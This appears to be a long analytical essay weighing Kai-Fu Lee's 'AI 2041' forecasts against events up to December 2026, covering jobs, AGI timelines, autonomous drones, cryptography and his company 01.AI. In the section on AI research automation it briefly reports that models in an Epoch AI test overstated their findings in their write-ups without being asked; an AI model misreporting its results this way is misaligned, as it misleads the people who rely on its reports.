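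Lee was more convincing on dexterity. In his June 2021 speech he recalled from his years on the board of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, how hard it was to replace a worker's hands. But this conflicts with his forecast in *Time* that robots will do almost all household chores by 2041, since every home is an unfamiliar place full of awkward objects. Both could be right only if chores need much less dexterity than they seem to. The forecast still has fifteen years to come true, but when the robotics firm 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

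The evidence on empathy is mixed. Ma reports that Lee told a *Fortune* forum in March 2024 that AI could fake empathy, but that people would not accept the fake for at least fifty years. Many people already accept it for some purposes. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That does not show that patients would accept a robot nurse, and care work remains one of the stronger entries on Lee's list.

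### Retraining, redistribution and basic income

Lee's remedy has three parts, "relearn, recalibrate, and renaissance". Workers whose jobs are at risk should get early warning and subsidised training. Employers should redesign jobs so that AI does the routine part, which would give doctors, for example, more time to comfort patients. In the longer run, people with more free time would turn to art, science and craft. He also expected unpaid work with social value, such as visiting the elderly, and new occupations that nobody could predict, just as nobody in 2001 foresaw Uber drivers.

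This plan's weakness is that it relies on the list of safe skills. A bookkeeper who took Lee's advice in 2021 and retrained in analysis or strategy would now face the same threat. Lee himself told an audience in October 2021 that people might retrain for less routine jobs only to lose those too, and that this could lead to depression and addiction (Parsons, 2021, *Twenty Years From Now*). Training looks safer in nursing or aircraft repair, two of the fields that Lee praised Amazon for subsidising.

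He was less keen on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. The commentary warns governments against adopting it "blindly" in place of training. He objected partly because replacing people's jobs with government money would leave many of them feeling useless, as he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He did not oppose all redistribution, and in Salesforce's *Why AI Redefines What It Means to Be Human* he called some form of it inevitable. In December 2026 he proposed taxing the wealth that AI creates and giving the money to displaced workers, though he admitted that poor countries may have no "AI tycoons to tax".

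### What Lee's percentages mean

Lee has given several figures for the share of jobs that AI will take. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports the most recent one.

| When | Lee's claim | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI will "probably replace 50% of human jobs", later put at ten years | 2027 |
| 2018 | About 50% of the world's jobs are "in danger" | 2033 to 2048 |
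| 2019 | AI could displace about 40% of jobs within 15 years | 2034 |
| March 2024 | The 50% forecast is "uncannily accurate" | 2027 |
| December 2026 | 40% is "a very conservative estimate" | 2034, if he kept the 2019 deadline |

These numbers could measure three different things. *Exposure* is the share of work that AI could do. *Displacement* is the share of jobs or tasks that people have lost to machines. *Unemployment* is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one.

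Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and AI could do half of each person's tasks, so exposure is 50 percent. Employers automate only some of those tasks and cut 60 jobs, so displacement is 6 percent. Of the 60 people who lost their jobs, 45 find other work, 5 retire and 10 are still looking. If everyone had a job at the start, unemployment is now about 1 percent.

Lee's 50 percent figure probably began as an estimate of how many jobs could be automated. In an essay on his firm's website, Lee attributes the claim that AI will replace half of human jobs to "an Oxford study". This is almost certainly the 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne, which estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk because machines could do them. The paper did not forecast how many would disappear. According to a review by AI and Faith, Lee once made this distinction, saying that AI would be able to automate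 close to half of American jobs within ten to twenty years but that actual losses would be lower. In *We Are Here To Create*, he speaks of half of our "job tasks".

"Uncannily accurate" is defensible if the forecast is read as a claim about exposure to AI. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that language models with suitable software could greatly speed up about half of all tasks in the American economy. But speeding up tasks is a looser standard than replacing workers. Lee said "replace" in 2017 and "displace" in later versions, and read that way, his forecast for 2027 is about to fail by a huge margin.

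### What has happened to jobs

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, which matters because a firm can use AI to avoid recruiting without laying anyone off. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month.

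The count is unreliable and could be too high or too low. Some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others don't disclose its role in their cuts. The count also leaves out jobs that firms never filled. But even if it missed 99 out of every 100 displaced workers, the true total would be about 21 million, or 13 percent of American jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counted, though many of these construction jobs will end once the building work is finished.

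Call centres are a fairer test of Lee's theory because he named telemarketing as a job that AI would take over completely. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. At this rate, call centre employment would be about 30 percent below the peak by 2041. Lee was right that employment would fall, but AI would have to spread much faster to take over the whole occupation by then.

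The book's forecast on jobs is still open, unlike its forecast for 2027. In October 2021 Lee expected displacement to peak in five to fifteen years, a window that has only just begun, and unemployment to take 20 to 25 years to level off. The McKinsey Global Institute, which Ganglani cites, projects that about 36 million American jobs will disappear by 2035 and 41 million new ones will appear. The losses would equal a little over a fifth of today's jobs, about half of Lee's "very conservative" estimate. Only one displaced worker in seven would have a smooth path to a new job.

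In a December 2026 interview, Lee abandoned much of the theory behind "The Job Savior". He said the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things", including analysis, brainstorming and strategy, and explained that language models and agents had advanced faster than he predicted. He now considers the most important job to be directing AI workers and answering for the results, since AI "can't take accountability". The job's safety therefore depends on a social rule about responsibility, which a company or a government could change, and no longer on what machines are unable to do.

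### Is everything getting cheaper?

In the book's last story, "Dreaming of Plenitude", Australia gives its citizens a "Basic Life Card" that covers essential needs, and a second currency rewards voluntary work. In the commentary, which Gardels quotes, Lee predicts an age in which food, clothing, shelter and energy cost next to nothing to produce. Health care, education and entertainment would gradually follow. He told the Chinese conference that solar power and batteries would cut the price of electricity to a tenth within twenty years. American households paid about a quarter more per unit in 2025 than in 2021, an increase somewhat above general inflation.

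Productivity shows no sign of such a change yet. American output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). Twenty years at that rate would raise output per hour by about half. Cutting the labour needed for each product to a tenth in that time would take growth of about 12 percent a year. Lee also argued that plenty already existed in theory, since America threw away $218 billion worth of food in 2020 and could have ended hunger for $25 billion a year. But people went hungry anyway, which suggests that cheap production is not enough. Workers' share of income is also shrinking slightly. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began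 in 1929, according to the *International Business Times* article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026).

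## Was the book right about superintelligence and the main dangers, and what does Lee say now?

Lee's list of safe jobs depended on his broader forecast that nobody would build AGI by 2041. As of December 2026, that forecast could still come true, but his argument for it no longer holds. His warning about cheap autonomous weapons has held up much better.

### The case against AGI by 2041

Lee makes the argument in his commentary on "Twin Sparrows", in a passage that readers copied to Goodreads. It has four steps:

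1. Researchers have made little progress in modelling creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking (working out what would have happened if things had been different), emotions and consciousness.
2. Solving these problems will probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning".
3. AI has had only one such breakthrough in more than sixty years.
4. A dozen in the next twenty years is therefore unlikely.

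The conclusion follows if the premises are right. At one breakthrough every sixty years, the expected number in twenty years is a third. If breakthroughs arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly n of them is e^−λ · λ^n / n!, where λ is the expected number, here 1/3. One event gives only a rough estimate of a rate, so the table also gives the chances if breakthroughs came ten times as often. It includes a row for five because Lee later told the Economic Club of New York (2024) that he had thought AGI needed "five or six more huge breakthroughs".

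| Breakthroughs needed | Chance in 20 years at one per 60 years | Chance in 20 years at ten per 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 | About 3 in a quadrillion | About 1 in 5,000 |
| At least 5 | About 1 in 40,000 | 24% |
| At least 1 | 28% | 96% |

A dozen breakthroughs would be very unlikely even if Lee had underestimated the rate tenfold. His forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how many breakthroughs AGI needs. He names six unsolved problems but does not explain why they would take twelve breakthroughs, or why one advance could not solve several of them.

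He also has to count breakthroughs the same way in the second and third steps. If the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's chatbots, was a breakthrough, then AI had two within about five years, and Lee's rate is much too low. If it was only a refinement of deep learning, then refinements can improve AI a great deal, and some of his six problems may not need a breakthrough.

### Proofs, long tasks and new ideas

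Reasoning was on Lee's list, and AI systems now reason at a level few people reach. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not, and proof-checking software confirmed the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. This work seems to involve both reasoning and creativity.

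Developers got this far by extending deep learning. They built larger networks and added a training stage in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training program reinforces whatever worked.

Models can also work for longer without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports "time horizons" measured by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and many jobs lack the clear goals of a software task.

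The best evidence for Lee comes from research on AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose models that had never seen the paper on that method and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings.

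This result comes from one method and two models, and newer models have since appeared. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense. Software can quickly check whether a proof is valid, whereas someone looking for a better training method, or for the breakthroughs Lee says are missing, must choose among vague ideas using slow, noisy experiments.

Some forecasters expect AI to get past this obstacle very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Doubling the rate of progress would raise the expected number of breakthroughs in Lee's calculation only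 from a third to two-thirds. These forecasters disagree with him because they don't think a dozen breakthroughs are necessary, and the record since 2021 supports them on that point.

### What "in every way" protects

Lee's best defence is his definition of AGI, which requires a machine to match human intelligence "in every way", including emotions and consciousness. A model can prove a theorem without feeling anything. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and asking the model would not settle the matter, because a network that learned from human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. Even if a machine beat people at every task, Lee could still say that it fell short. He also forecast, more modestly, that AI would surpass people at more and more tasks while people stayed ahead at many others, and this has held so far.

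But a forecast that no evidence could refute deserves little credit. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that standard, the forecast that AGI will not arrive by 2041 looks doubtful.

The definition is also a poor guide to danger, since a machine that could design a weapon would be just as dangerous without emotions. Lee blames AI's harms on "humans who use AI maliciously or carelessly", which gives little weight to the possibility that a capable system might act against a careful user's wishes. The inflated reports in Epoch's test are a small example, because nobody had asked the models to exaggerate.

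### Cheap drones

Lee was more worried about weapons. In the commentary on "Quantum Genocide", he describes a $1,000 drone that finds and kills a politician, and calls this "a clear and present danger". In an excerpt published by *The Atlantic* in September 2021, he called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He estimated that 10,000 drones could wipe out half a city and might cost as little as $10 million. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country knows who attacked it, but a drone swarm might be impossible to trace. He also doubted that armies would keep a person in control of each weapon, because doing so would give up the advantage of speed.

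The war in Ukraine has confirmed much of this. Most attack drones there have a human pilot, but jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, which gave armies a reason to adopt autonomy. Engineers added small computers that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone on their own for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. For a $500 drone, that cuts the cost of a hit from $2,500–5,000 to about $700, not counting the computer.

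Cheap drones have also reached targets that once required an air force. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers on their airfields. The United States used a low-cost attack drone, the roughly $35,000 LUCAS, against Iran in early 2026. These attacks support what Lee said about cost more than what he said about autonomy, since people planned them and chose the targets. States carried them out, and an untraceable swarm used by a small group remains a forecast. Besides spending $10 million, the group would have to store, launch and coordinate 10,000 aircraft without attracting attention.

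Diplomats have moved much more slowly. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The expert group negotiating in Geneva works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement there. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

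Lee therefore picked the right danger to put first for the 2020s. That doesn't show that superintelligence is distant, because he based that view on his claim that it would need a dozen breakthroughs.

### Two ways to break a code

The scientist in "Quantum Genocide" also steals bitcoins with a quantum computer. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a secret 256-bit number k, can spend its coins. The public key is Q = kG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing Q from k is easy, but working back from Q to k would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer do it quickly. Some early wallets, holding roughly 1.7 million bitcoins, display Q permanently, so a thief could take as long as necessary to find k.

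Estimates of how large a machine this requires have fallen. Quantum bits, or qubits, are so prone to error that engineers need many physical qubits to make one reliable qubit. Webber and colleagues estimated in early 2022 that breaking a Bitcoin key in a day would take 13 million physical qubits. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 could do it in minutes. The same month, a team from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that about 26,000 qubits made from individual atoms could break a similar key in a few days. That is too slow to intercept a payment, which the network usually confirms in about ten minutes, but fast enough to steal from an old wallet.

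Existing machines are still far too small and unreliable. IBM's 2023 Condor chip has 1,121 qubits. Lee told the Economic Club of New York that quantum computing would probably take about ten years, if it worked, and would arrive "almost for sure" within twenty. The falling estimates make his timeline more plausible. He was wrong to add that all existing software, including generative AI, would then have to be rebuilt. Quantum computers offer large gains only on certain kinds of problem.

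AI may have found a way to break cryptography before quantum computers could. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, said that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although outsiders cannot yet tell whether its signatures are affected. Lee expected the threat to come from quantum computers. He thought AI would struggle with reasoning until after 2041, so he had little reason to expect it to find such weaknesses through mathematics.

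### Can technology repair its own harms?

Lee tends to expect technical solutions to technical harms, as he did with deepfake detectors. In his commentary on "Isle of Happiness", he proposes two for privacy. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that decrypts data only while working on it, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Companies use both, but both can leak. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct private pictures from the changes alone. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Better engineering can reduce these leaks, but it would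 not help the guests in Chen's story. Their host wants to use their data to engineer their happiness, and neither method limits what a system's owner does with its results.

### Lee joins the race and leaves it

In his 2023 foreword to *AI 2041*, Lee announces an age of "AI 2.0", but says AGI has not arrived, because models "cannot do everything that humans can". He quotes the statement in which Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and others ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He doesn't say whether he agrees, and soon turns to weapons, disinformation and jobs. He also mentions that he is starting a company.

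By February 2024, Lee's company, 01.AI, was building large language models, and he was speaking much more boldly. He told the Economic Club of New York that AI had reached roughly "IQ 300" and become "super, super, superhuman" in two years, though he admitted that this was "not IQ exactly". His comparison was mainly about breadth, since he said a few hundred PhDs in a room could match the machine by finding the right expert for each question. He thought the world was "definitely not ready" and would have supported a pause in development if anyone could enforce one.

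In the same conversation, he took back the core of his argument against AGI. He said it had seemed "inconceivable" to him that teaching a machine to predict the next word could lead to AGI, but OpenAI "was proven right". He also insisted that the book had foreseen everything except the speed, which is inconsistent with that admission. If he thought the method needed five or six more breakthroughs and it did not, he had misunderstood what the method could do, as well as how soon.

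01.AI was worth more than $1 billion within eight months of its founding, but in January 2025 it moved most of its model-training team to Alibaba Cloud and gave up on giant models and AGI, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*), Lee conceded the model race after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. The company now adapts other developers' models, including DeepSeek's, for business customers. It closed its public model platform in September 2026 and secured hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in October (TechNode, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment*). It plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027 (Chang, 2026, *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*).

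Lee's use of the term "AI 2.0" changed along with his business. In the foreword, it meant general models trained on vast amounts of unlabelled data. By 2026, Huxiu notes, he was using it for AI connected to a company's real operations, which is what 01.AI sells. Huxiu calls the term a sales story with no agreed technical meaning.

### The missing "right brain"

In August 2026, at an event for his new book, Lee said that AI had surpassed people's "left brain" but still lacked a "right brain", by which he meant empathy, taste and vision. According to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, he argued that AI could not have conceived the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT, because no data suggested that they were worth trying.

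The argument is too broad. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program that Lee praises in the book's introduction, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human examples. Claude's counterexample was not in its training data either. A computer can produce its own evidence when it can check the result. Lee's argument is stronger for the iPhone, because nobody could have tested that idea without spending years and a lot of money on it. Epoch's experiment also supports this view.

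Lee now thinks AI can match far more human abilities than he did in 2021, when he still thought strategy was safe from it. He has also withdrawn his claim about how many breakthroughs language models needed. But he still believes some abilities, including empathy, will remain unique to people.

Lee's current view also suits his business. 信報 reports in *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* ("01.AI Seeks Hong Kong Listing Next Year") that 01.AI calls its product "Boss AI" and that Lee describes the company as "China's Palantir", after the American data-analysis firm. To buy the product, a customer has to believe that AI is strong enough to help run a company now but still needs a human boss to direct it. In the *People's Daily* in August 2026, Lee warned that companies had less time to convert to AI than most people realised, and recommended that chief executives manage with an AI of their own. He told executives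 in December that they could hire 10,000 AI workers with an IQ of 300, Ganglani reports. He gave the same figure in February 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so it is better read as a slogan than a measurement.

His views on AGI have also changed with the company's fortunes. In November 2026 he said that Chinese firms existed to make money and were not so concerned "to win AGI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Chinese companies are born to make money*). By then his own firm had stopped pursuing AGI. But commercial interest cannot explain all his errors. In 2021 he was already a major AI investor with a strong incentive to promise AGI, yet he forecast that it would not come.
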